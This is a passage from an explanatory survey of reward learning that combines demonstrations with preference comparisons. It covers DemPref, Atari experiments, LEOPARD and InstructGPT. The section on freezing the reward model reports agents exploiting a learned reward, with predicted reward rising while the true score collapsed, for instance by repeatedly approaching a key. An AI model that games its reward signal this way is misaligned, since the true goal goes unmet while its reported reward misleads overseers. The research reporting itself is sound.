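The order of the signals doesn't affect the estimate, because they are combined by multiplication. The teacher model determines how much weight each channel gets, so nobody has to choose the weights separately. The single assessment changes the odds by a factor of 9. The three demonstrations change them by a factor of 8 if the model assumes the owner has no habit, and by a factor of less than 1.4 if it allows for one.

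However, the weights are only as accurate as the robot's model of the teacher. After ten clockwise demonstrations, a robot that assumes the teacher has no habit of stirring clockwise gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that clockwise stirring is required. It would then take four separate "fine" assessments to bring that probability below one half.

The final probabilities also depend on the grounding. This calculation treats "fine" as a label that is usually correct. Jeon and colleagues' grounding instead treats it as a choice between the anticlockwise attempt and the clockwise stirring that the owner expected. If the direction doesn't matter, the two are equally good, so the likelihood of "fine" is 0.5 rather than 0.9, and the final probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.22.

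### Demonstrations as a starting point

Keeping track of two possibilities is easy, but a robot arm may have to balance speed, height and distance from obstacles in any proportion. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) developed DemPref for this kind of problem. The method uses demonstrations to get a rough estimate of the reward function, then improves it by asking the teacher to compare attempts. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) changed how DemPref chooses its questions and analysed the order of demonstrations and comparisons.

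Like Abbeel and Ng's method, DemPref assumes that the return is a weighted sum of known features, $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$. At first, all weights of length at most 1 are equally likely. The demonstrations $\xi_1, \ldots, \xi_L$ change this to

$$b_0(w) \propto P(w) \, \exp\left(\beta_D \, w \cdot \sum_{j=1}^{L} \phi(\xi_j)\right)$$

The robot then shows the teacher a set $Q$ of attempts, usually two, and the teacher picks one, $q$. After each answer the robot updates its belief:

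$$b_{i+1}(w) \propto P(q \mid Q, w) \, b_i(w)$$

The coefficient $\beta_D$ is small, at 0.02 in most of Bıyık and colleagues' experiments. If the demonstration's return is 10 higher under one set of weights than under another, the demonstration raises the odds of the first set over the second by only 22%, so later answers can easily outweigh a clumsy demonstration.

The formula for $b_0$ leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann model, which depends on $w$ and accounts for what else the teacher could have done. The omission can mislead the robot. If every possible cup of tea is hot, a demonstration with hot tea is no evidence of whether the owner likes heat, but the formula still makes a positive weight on heat more likely.

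### Choosing the next question

The first version of DemPref chose its questions by volume removal, a standard method that tries to eliminate as many candidate weights as possible with each answer. In Bıyık and colleagues' version, if the robot predicts answer $q$ with probability $p(q)$, the method looks for the question with the highest value of

$$1 - \sum_{q} p(q)^2$$

With two options, this score is highest when the robot considers both answers equally likely. That can happen because the robot doesn't know what the teacher wants or because the teacher sees no difference between the options. The score is the same in either case, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the teacher identical attempts always gets the highest possible score.

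They suggest choosing the question with the highest expected information gain instead:

$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(q \mid w, Q)\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the teacher's weights, and it is high when the teacher finds the question hard.

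Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer strong or weak tea, and it can ask about three pairs of cups:

| Steeping times | Chance that the owner picks the cup they prefer | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes and 4 minutes | No better cup, so 50% for each | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 minutes and 4 minutes 6 seconds | 55% | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 3 minutes and 5 minutes | 95% | 0.5 | 0.71 |

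Volume removal rates all three questions equally. Information gain takes about as much computation, but it picks the last question, which is worth about a hundred times as much as the second.

Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer gives each question a cost $c(Q)$, and the robot asks the question with the highest value of $I(w; q \mid Q) - c(Q)$. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot should stop exactly when this difference is negative for every question. Several answers together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone, so if every question's information gain is less than its cost, the same is true of any series of questions.

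For example, if each question has a cost of 0.1 bits, the robot should stop once no question is expected to provide at least 0.1 bits of information. Choosing the cost is difficult because somebody has to decide how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues used a cost that favoured attempts differing mainly in one feature. They tuned it on 100 simulated users and tested it on another 100. In all four environments, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

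### DemPref in simulation and on a robot arm

Palan and colleagues first tested whether demonstrations save questions. They used a driving simulator, a lunar lander and a simulated Fetch robot arm, and measured how closely the direction of the estimated weights matched that of the true weights. The table shows how many questions the robot needed without a demonstration to do as well as it did with one demonstration and ten questions:

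| Task | Questions needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|
| Driving | 30 |
| Lunar lander | 35 |
| Fetch arm | 20 |

A single demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 questions. Three demonstrations gave better results than one with the lander and early in the driving task, but worse results with the arm, though still better than none. A planning program produced the demonstrations, and Palan and colleagues attribute the worse results to the lower quality of its demonstrations on the arm, which is harder to control. Several poor demonstrations lead the robot to assign more probability to the wrong weights, so it needs more answers to correct them.

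The same paper tests iterated correction, which keeps using the demonstration after the first step. The teacher ranks the demonstration alongside the robot's new attempts, and whichever ranks highest takes the demonstration's place in the next question. Every question then includes at least one reasonable attempt. With a poor initial demonstration, ten of these questions taught the robot as much as about 20 ordinary questions in the lander task and far more than 25 in the driving task. With a good one, they taught it as much as about 15 and 20 ordinary questions, respectively. Full rankings also helped by themselves. Ranking three attempts was as useful as picking the best of five.

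Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each person used both inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions chosen by volume removal. Palan and colleagues picked these amounts because, with them, the two systems had come about equally close to the true weights in simulation.

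Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and they would rather use DemPref again ($p = 0.0201$ for each question, meaning that a result this strong would occur about 2% of the time if people had no preference). The robots that had learned only from demonstrations often didn't try to reach the target. They had put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one of the test layouts the block was closer than in training.

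Participants did not find DemPref reliably easier to use ($p = 0.297$). Several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question, and one had trouble understanding what the questions were for. Many also found it difficult to steer the arm from a keyboard, which put demonstrations at a disadvantage in the comparison with DemPref. The study had no group that only answered questions, so the evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of questions needed comes from the simulations.

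The complaint about unclear questions supports the switch to information gain. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing questions in four simulated environments, with 100 runs in each, and learning was faster with information gain in all four. They then asked 15 people about simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people about the real arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order. People found the information gain questions easier in all three tasks ($p < 0.005$). In the two simulated tasks, they also saw fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from the information gain questions.

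DemPref must still be given all the relevant features in advance. If the owner cares about noise and the robot's list contains only heat and strength, DemPref cannot learn the right weights from any sequence of demonstrations and questions. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compares DemPref with a more flexible method, using 500 simulated people who each gave one demonstration and then ten answers. Bayesian methods such as DemPref did as well or better when the robot had all the relevant features, but the flexible method was more suitable when some were missing.

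### Which channel should come first?

The product rule gives the same estimate whatever order the evidence arrives in, but the order can affect which questions the robot asks. If the owner has already demonstrated tea with milk, the robot doesn't need to ask about tea without milk.

Bıyık and colleagues use this idea to argue that demonstrations should come first. Let $D$ be the demonstrations, $q^*$ the answer to the best question the robot can find after seeing them, and $\tilde{q}$ the answer to the question it would have chosen before. With $I$ for the expected information about the weights,

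$$I(w; D, q^*) = I(w; D) + I(w; q^* \mid D) \ge I(w; D) + I(w; \tilde{q} \mid D) = I(w; \tilde{q}, D)$$

The demonstrations provide the same information no matter when the robot receives them. The inequality holds because the robot chose the first question knowing $D$, so no other question could be expected to add more information.

This argument is sound for a single question, but Bıyık and colleagues also apply it to a series of questions. There it has a gap, because DemPref chooses each question without planning for later ones, and choosing the best question each time doesn't always produce the best series. The argument also requires demonstrations that don't depend on what the robot has asked, but an owner who has noticed that the robot keeps asking about milk might give a more useful demonstration afterwards.

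In simulations with one ideal demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first was slightly but consistently better in all four environments. Leaving the demonstration out did much more harm, especially when the robot had asked few questions.

Jeon and colleagues tested a robot that asked for either a demonstration or a comparison in each of ten rounds, choosing whichever it expected to leave fewer candidate reward functions. The robot learned in four grids of 25 by 25 tiles, where the reward depended on tile colour, and was tested in four others. Across 50 different true reward functions, demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons later. Using both led to smaller losses in the test grids than demonstrations alone, and did so in fewer rounds than comparisons alone.

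The simulated teacher in this test never made a mistake. The robot also judged a comparison by its worst possible answer and a demonstration by its average result, which gave demonstrations a slight advantage. For both reasons, the test is weak evidence about which order works best with a real person.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) calculated how much information the best demonstration and the best comparison provide at different levels of teacher rationality. Demonstrations were more informative when the teacher was highly rational, and comparisons were more informative when the teacher made many mistakes, even though the rationality coefficient was the same for both kinds of evidence.

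The size of the choice set explains this. Suppose a kitchen has 100 drinks, of which the owner's favourite is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The robot knows that the favourite is one of four teas. It can ask the owner to make a drink or to choose between two of the teas, which on average provides this much information:

| Rationality coefficient | Making a drink (bits) | Choosing between two teas (bits) |
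|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

With a coefficient of 1, the owner makes one of the other 96 drinks about 94% of the time, which shows the robot nothing about the four teas. A comparison leaves those drinks out. With a coefficient of 10, the owner nearly always makes the favourite, so the robot can identify it at once.

One channel may also be harder to use than the other, so the learner needs a separate coefficient for each. Ghosal and colleagues estimate the coefficients by asking people to teach a reward function that the robot already knows. In their test, seven people answered comparisons and steered through a grid with slippery controls. Using the estimated coefficients instead of a default of 1 helped the robot learn from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose between the channels,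 because it no longer relied on demonstrations that were mostly slips. The sample was small, but the result fits the calculation. When the coefficient is uncertain, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing too low, since a robot that guesses too high will treat mistakes as strong evidence.

If the robot could ask unlimited questions, it might not need demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that error-free comparisons of any two trajectories leave less ambiguity than optimal demonstrations. A demonstration shows only that one trajectory is at least as good as others from the same starting situation, while a comparison can involve trajectories from different starting situations. The proof assumes that the demonstrator chooses a whole trajectory, so it doesn't cover the pouring example, where the owner chose a risk. For tasks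 it does cover, demonstrations are useful because they reduce the number of questions the robot needs to ask.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) reports that designers still usually train a model on demonstrations first and comparisons second. The paper points out that when these are separate stages, the second can erase what the model learned only from the demonstrations. The product rule avoids this because the demonstrations remain part of the estimate. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to neural-network reward models and train on all the kinds of feedback together, in any order.

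### The teacher's choice of channel

So far, the robot or its designer has decided which channel to use. When the owner can choose between channels, the choice is also evidence about what the owner wants. If the owner could easily have shown the robot a better route to the table but switched it off instead, perhaps no route was acceptable.

Jeon and colleagues model this as an earlier choice, made in the same Boltzmann way. Let $\mathcal{C}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{C}_n$ be the choice sets of the available channels. The teacher picks channel $i$ with probability

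$$P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta_0 \bar{G}_R(\mathcal{C}_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_0 \bar{G}_R(\mathcal{C}_j)}}$$

where $\bar{G}_R(\mathcal{C}_i)$ is the average return that the teacher can expect from using that channel. The coefficient $\beta_0$ measures how well the teacher chooses between channels. The learner multiplies this probability by the likelihood of the signal itself.

Suppose the robot is carrying tea and every route to the table goes through a puddle. The owner can stop the robot, which is worth 0, or push it onto another route. Delivering the tea is worth 2 if the owner doesn't mind wet footprints and −2 if they do. With $\beta_0 = 1$, the owner stops the robot 12% of the time if they don't mind and 88% of the time if they do. Seeing the owner stop the robot therefore multiplies the odds that they mind by about seven.

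Jeon and colleagues tested whether a robot can learn from a person's choice of feedback, using a grid with lava where a simulated person could switch the robot off or correct its path. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so switching off was best. A robot that considered why the person chose to switch it off became more confident that lava was bad than a robot that ignored the choice. In another layout, the person corrected the robot when they could have switched it off, and the robot learned that reaching the goal was important. In both layouts, the robot behaved better in new grids when it used this extra information, and the benefit was larger when the simulated person was better at choosing.

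When the person chose between the channels at random, a robot that assumed a deliberate choice drew the wrong conclusions and behaved worse. When the person chose at least moderately well, an inaccurate value of $\beta_0$ did little harm. Jeon and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the choice of channel when a person seems to choose badly. For example, an owner might stop the robot only because the off switch is within reach and the robot's arm isn't. A robot that treats this as a deliberate choice could conclude that the owner would rather have no tea than a wet floor.

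## Does the combination work better in games and robots?

DemPref and similar methods start with a short list of features, so the learner only has to find the weights. In a video game, the learner gets only the pixels on the screen, and nobody can write such a list. The learner has to estimate the reward function with a neural network while it is still learning to play.

If a learner does better with both channels than with one, there are three possible reasons. It may have identified the goal better, for example because a comparison showed that the owner doesn't enjoy spills. It may have found exploration easier, because a demonstration showed it situations it would rarely reach by trial and error. Or it may just have had more data, because somebody spent an extra hour teaching it.

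Researchers can rule out extra data as the cause of a higher score by holding the total amount of teaching fixed and changing only the mix of demonstrations and assessments. They can rule out exploration by having every learner choose from the same ready-made set of trajectories. Few experiments do either, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the learner has a better estimate of what its teacher wants.

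### Nine Atari games without the score

In 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games without letting them see the score. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. Training went like this:

1. The agent learns to imitate the demonstrations.
2. It plays the game, and an annotator compares pairs of short clips of its play, each about 1.7 seconds long.
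3. A reward model learns to predict the annotator's choices, using the Bradley-Terry model.
4. The agent practises with the predicted rewards. The annotator keeps comparing new clips, and the reward model keeps learning from them.

The demonstrations stay in the agent's training data throughout training. One term in the training objective pushes the estimated value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin.

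In some runs the demonstrations were also used to train the reward model directly. A program paired each clip from the first 500 comparisons with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as better. This produced 1,000 extra labels without any work from the annotator.

The reward model also allows for careless annotators. It assumes that 10% of answers are random, so if it predicts that the annotator will choose a clip with probability $\hat{P}$, training uses

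$$\hat{P}_e = 0.9\,\hat{P} + 0.05$$

The model gives the less likely answer about a pair at least a 5% chance, so a single wrong label can't distort it much.

The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones had 3,400, 1,700 and about 1,100. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. The table gives approximate scores after 50 million steps with the full schedule. The last column includes the automatic labels.

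| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons alone | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from more labels | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
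| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In the detailed results, it did so in every game except Private Eye, but these apparently include runs with more labels. Imitation alone does badly in most Atari games, so it was easy to beat. In most games the combined agent also scored far below the person it had learned from.

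Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman performance in two games, Pong and Enduro. An agent that only imitates can't significantly exceed its demonstrator, so the comparisons must have contributed something. But the demonstrator was weak at both games and lost at Pong by eight points on average. An agent trained on comparisons alone did just as well at Pong and better at Enduro, where the demonstrations hurt performance.

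### Why demonstrations helped in some games

Demonstrations helped a great deal in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. Ibarz and colleagues had picked the first three because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that an agent acting at random almost never scores. The annotator then sees nothing to prefer in its clips and has to call most pairs equal. More labels don't help, because they would cover the same aimless behaviour. An agent that starts by imitating an expert reaches parts of the game where its clips differ.

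In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference. If they helped mainly by revealing the goal, they should have helped in more of the games that are easy to explore. The results suggest that most of the gain came from help with exploration.

In games such as Montezuma's Revenge, the agent also needed the demonstrations throughout training. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the pressure to imitate, scores fell in those games, though they rose in Enduro. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, was enough to improve performance significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set.

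The Private Eye results are harder to explain by exploration alone. Adding comparisons to imitation made performance much worse unless the reward model also learned from the automatic labels. Those labels marked the expert's behaviour as good, including in places the agent rarely reached, so they may have helped to identify the goal, but they were also extra data.

Each schedule used the same number of comparisons with and without demonstrations, so the demonstrations were extra teaching, but they added little time. At 15 steps per second, the expert's recordings lasted between 12 and 84 minutes per game. Ibarz and colleagues assume that a person can make 750 comparisons an hour, so the full schedule takes about nine hours. Relative to the best result in each game, the learner did better in its worst game with half as many comparisons, plus demonstrations and automatic labels, than in its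 median game with the full schedule and no demonstrations. The combined teaching took at most six hours of human time, so more human time can't explain the advantage.

Neither demonstrations nor assessments were enough to solve Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots enemies and has to surface with rescued divers, because the agent never learned to surface. One reason is that the program's error-free comparisons showed only which clip was better, not by how much, so the reward model had trouble learning that the rescue was worth much more than shooting. The designers had also removed the breaks between games, which made staying underwater and shooting a good strategy.

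### Labels from people

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to compare clips, on both the full and half schedules. The contractors had no experience of reinforcement learning and were told to judge only what happened in the clip. Their labels gave results similar to the program's in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Some of the difference came from people mislabelling between 5% and 10% of pairs. In tests with artificial errors, this rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where few labels are informative.

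The rest came from what people chose to reward. In Pong and Breakout they preferred clips in which the agent hit the ball, even though only points count, so the agent sometimes let the ball go to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge people penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same useless movement. It resembles the dog that paces along the path for treats, although here people only chose between clips.

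An agent in these runs can get a low game score even if it understood its annotator. For example, an annotator who penalises deaths may want a careful player. The test can't distinguish this from a misunderstanding, because it measures success by a score that the annotator wasn't trying to maximise.

### Freezing the reward model

By the end of a successful run, the reward model has learned from thousands of comparisons, so it ought to work well for training a new agent. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from the best run in each game and using it to train another agent from scratch.

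The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overvalued.

Rewards with slightly wrong timing can cause this. Suppose a reward model gives some of the credit for picking up a key to the moment just before the player touches it. An agent can then collect this credit repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away, whereas picking up the key earns it only once. The model's predictions can still match the score closely on its training trajectories, because none of them include this behaviour.

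When the reward model keeps learning, the annotator sees clips of the agent exploiting it and marks that behaviour down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, though scores sometimes dipped temporarily during ordinary training, especially with noisy labels. They conclude that feedback during training prevents lasting exploitation in Atari games.

The result also limits what the original success shows about identifying the reward function. The learner behaved well, but its learned reward function was reliable only near the behaviour that the annotator had recently checked. The correction also depends on an annotator who can recognise the exploit in a 1.7-second clip. Here the annotator was usually a program with access to the true score, so it never rated the exploit as good behaviour.

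### Assessments alone in small worlds

Exploration can be a serious obstacle even in a small grid. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks*, taught simulated agents with demonstrations and with praise and criticism. All three algorithms they tried learned so slowly from praise and criticism alone that the researchers left this condition out of the evaluation.

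The Behavior Aware Modeling algorithm uses demonstrations to learn how the world works as well as what the teacher wants. In one task, an agent has to reach a field that it can enter only with a plough, but it doesn't know which implement it needs. If the teacher takes a detour to fetch the plough, the algorithm infers that the other implements would have failed, so the agent doesn't have to try them.

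In the simulations, each round began with a perfect demonstration of every task. In a second set of experiments, the agent then attempted each task itself while the simulated teacher assessed it. These attempts greatly improved a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that builds its model of the world only from what it has seen happen. Loftin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the agent's own exploration, in which it made mistakes and saw the effects of actions that a perfect demonstrator never takes.

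An agent that practised without assessments might therefore have gained nearly as much, but the experiment had no such group for comparison. It also didn't hold the amount of teaching fixed, because the assessments were added to the demonstrations.

A web study with 58 people supports Behavior Aware Modeling. In the largest farming task, agents trained with it reached 80% of the best possible return in 20 of 31 sessions, compared with 12 for the standard method and 2 for behavioural cloning. But every participant could give both demonstrations and assessments, so the study compares algorithms and provides little evidence about what each kind of teaching contributes.

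### Training on both channels at once

The Atari agents learned from demonstrations first and from comparisons afterwards. With this order, the second stage can erase what the agents learned in the first. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* adds that some information from the demonstrations may never reach the reward model, for example if strong regularisation keeps the model too simple or the agent explores too little during the first stage.

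The paper proposes an algorithm called LEOPARD that puts all the evidence into a single objective. It treats each piece of feedback as a ranking. A comparison ranks one clip above another, and a demonstration ranks above everything that the agent has done. If $G(\xi)$ is the predicted return, each trajectory $\xi$ that ranks above something else contributes the probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\xi)}}{e^{\beta G(\xi)} + \sum_{\xi' \prec \xi} e^{\beta G(\xi')}}$$

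The sum runs over the trajectories that rank below $\xi$, so the learner doesn't have to consider every trajectory that the teacher could have produced. The reward model minimises

$$L = -\sum_{\xi} \ln P(\xi) + L_{\text{smooth}}$$

with one term for each position in each ranking. The last part discourages sudden jumps in reward from one step to the next.

For example, suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reward model predicts a return of 2 for a demonstration and 0 for each of three attempts. The demonstration's probability is 0.71, and its term in the loss is 0.34. If the agent then finds an exploit that raises one attempt's predicted return to 4, the probability drops to 0.12 and the term rises to 2.16. Training then lowers the predicted return for that attempt. The demonstrations therefore continue to help correct the reward model as the agent finds exploits, even ones no annotator has seen.

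This objective ranks the demonstration above the learner's attempts even when an attempt is better. If the robot can make better tea than its owner, the owner's cup still ranks higher. The owner's comparisons of the robot's attempts could show which attempt is best, but the owner's cup would still rank above it. This may matter in tasks such as Enduro, where the expert plays badly.

The experiments used two simulated running robots (Half Cheetah and Ant), a lunar lander and a grid with a cliff. All the feedback was synthetic. Each result is an average over 16 runs, except that the researchers removed some outliers for the cliff task. They first found how many comparisons LEOPARD needed to do moderately well with comparisons alone, and how many demonstrations it needed with demonstrations alone. The runs that combined the two used half of each amount, which kept the total amount of feedback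 the same by this measure.

The main rival used inverse reinforcement learning on the demonstrations and then trained on comparisons. The table shows its results at its best setting for each task, and also the results of its first stage alone with the full number of demonstrations:

| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff | Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, both channels | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
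| LEOPARD, demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Two stages, both channels | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| First stage, demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

With both channels, LEOPARD beat the two-stage method by a wide margin in every task. It also beat a third method, which combines comparisons with adversarial imitation learning. The two-stage method did worse with both channels than its first stage did with demonstrations alone, and much worse in three of the four tasks. This fits the warning about erased information, although the first stage also had twice as many demonstrations when used alone.

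The advantage of combining the channels is much less clear. LEOPARD did better with both channels than with demonstrations alone in two tasks and worse in the other two. In Half Cheetah the lead was 630, with standard errors of 386 and 555, so it could easily be due to chance. Adding demonstrations to comparisons clearly helped in the cliff task and probably in Ant. On this evidence, most of LEOPARD's advantage over competing methods comes from the way it learns, and a designer with plenty of good demonstrations may not gain much from swapping half of them for comparisons.

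Bad demonstrations also had mixed effects. Combining good and bad ones gave LEOPARD its best score in the cliff task (883) and its worst in Half Cheetah (2,870).

### Six reward models and their average

More kinds of feedback might help if each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tests this with simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gives a reward to a group of similar situations and actions. The ten tasks include making robots walk, controlling a robot arm and driving on a highway.

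Each of the six reward models learned from a different kind of feedback, using a dataset of about 10,000 items. Descriptions generally did best, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task, and other kinds often matched or beat comparisons.

The researchers then built a joint model by averaging the six models' predictions. A second version gave less weight to more uncertain predictions. In Half Cheetah, the joint approach matched the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, a task with a two-legged robot, it did no better than the average single kind and sometimes worse. More data therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, since the joint model used about six times as much feedback as each separate model.

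The choice of feedback types to combine seems to matter. In an earlier, simpler test in Half Cheetah, every pair that excluded corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections had given the weakest results, and including them often lowered the average. But each pair also had more data than either type alone, so this test doesn't show that the types complement each other.

Averaging separate models is also different from multiplying likelihoods. Suppose the comparisons contain no information about noise, but the demonstrations clearly show that the owner wants a quiet robot. Multiplying the likelihoods lets the demonstrations determine the estimate of the owner's preference about noise, while averaging gives the comparison model's arbitrary guess as much weight as the evidence from the demonstrations.

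The same paper suggests that a learner can perform well without having found the goal. In a simulated humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance even though the learned rewards correlated weakly with the true ones, particularly when the learned rewards came from demonstrations. In the Ant task, the correlation was high but the agents performed poorly. An agent needs rewards it can learn from, and these aren't always the most accurate ones.

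### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

Data is harder to collect with a physical robot. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, an overview of recent work, Bıyık writes that adapting a general-purpose robot model to one new task typically takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations. Comparisons are easier to give, but the robot may need an impractical number of them, so it matters which ones it asks for.

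Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people can't attend to everything while they demonstrate. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but give little thought to how close it comes to a person. A standard Bayesian learner treats both distances as deliberate, so it has to use its first questions to correct the mistake.

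Their robot looks for features that the demonstrator controlled poorly, using how much each feature varies. It also asks a language model which features are irrelevant to the task. It then adjusts what it learned from the demonstrations before asking anything:

| Feature | Example | Belief before the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | Distance to the laptop | Keep the estimate from the demonstrations |
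| Neglected | Distance to the person | Discard the estimate and treat all weights alike |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | Assume a weight close to zero |

The robot chooses questions by expected information gain, as in the later version of DemPref. Since most of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, it mainly asks about those. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on that feature.

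In simulations with two kinds of task, the adjusted belief gave results 13% better than the standard method after five questions and 11% better after ten. The largest gain was 31%, after four questions. But if the robot wrongly concludes that the teacher neglected a feature they had demonstrated well, it discards good evidence and does worse until the answers to its questions replace that evidence.

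Twelve people then answered questions about simulated videos of the coffee task. Everyone tried the standard and adjusted beliefs, both with and without the explanation, and made ten comparisons for each of two tasks in each of the four conditions. The adjusted belief and the explanation each improved the learned behaviour ($p < 0.001$ for both), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

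This is the clearest evidence here that a learner can identify the goal better by using one channel to direct the other. Every condition had the same number of answers, and the robot drew its questions from a ready-made collection of trajectories, so neither more labels nor easier exploration can explain the gain. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the demonstrations were simulated, and the researchers told participants the goal and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. No group used only one channel, so the study shows how to combine demonstrations and comparisons but doesn't measure how much each adds.

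The explanations can narrow people's focus too much. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's performance peaked early and then declined as it asked more questions. If people consider only the mug's distance from the person, their answers don't show how much closer to the laptop the mug may go to keep that distance. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to weigh all the features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus again once the robot has resolved its main uncertainty, but leave this for future work.

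Another way to fill the gap is to ask for more demonstrations. In an earlier study by the same researchers, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave corrective demonstrations on a real robot arm. In one condition, the robot first named the feature it was unsure about. Merker and colleagues compared the effort reported by those 12 people with that reported by the 12 who answered comparisons. Guiding the arm was far more physically demanding, at 31.7 versus 3.8 on a standard workload scale. Overall workload was 24.2 for demonstrations and 17.4 for comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.205$). Most of that difference disappeared when they left out physical effort.

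## How are demonstrations and assessments combined in language models?

For a language model, a demonstration is a person's written answer to a prompt, such as a question or an instruction. An assessment is a judgement of the model's own answers. The usual method is to train the model on demonstrations first and then on assessments.

Before either stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet. This is called pretraining. A pretrained model can write fluently, but it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because web pages often contain such lists.

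### InstructGPT

OpenAI used demonstrations and assessments in 2022 to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps, for which they hired about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. This step, known as supervised fine-tuning, is behavioural cloning applied to text.
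2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned to predict their rankings using the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to get higher scores. A penalty discouraged it from moving far from the fine-tuned model.

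Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a contractor who ranks nine answers provides 36 of them. These comparisons overlap, since if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. The ranking therefore carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 separate choices could carry. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from one ranking together.

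The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The largest InstructGPT model was the same size as GPT-3, and the contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples improved its answers, fine-tuning on demonstrations improved them further, and reinforcement learning gave the best results.

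The results of training in this order show that assessments can improve a model that has already learned from demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues report no version that learned from comparisons alone, so we can't tell from these results how much the model needed the demonstrations. The final model had also received more teaching than the one trained only on demonstrations.

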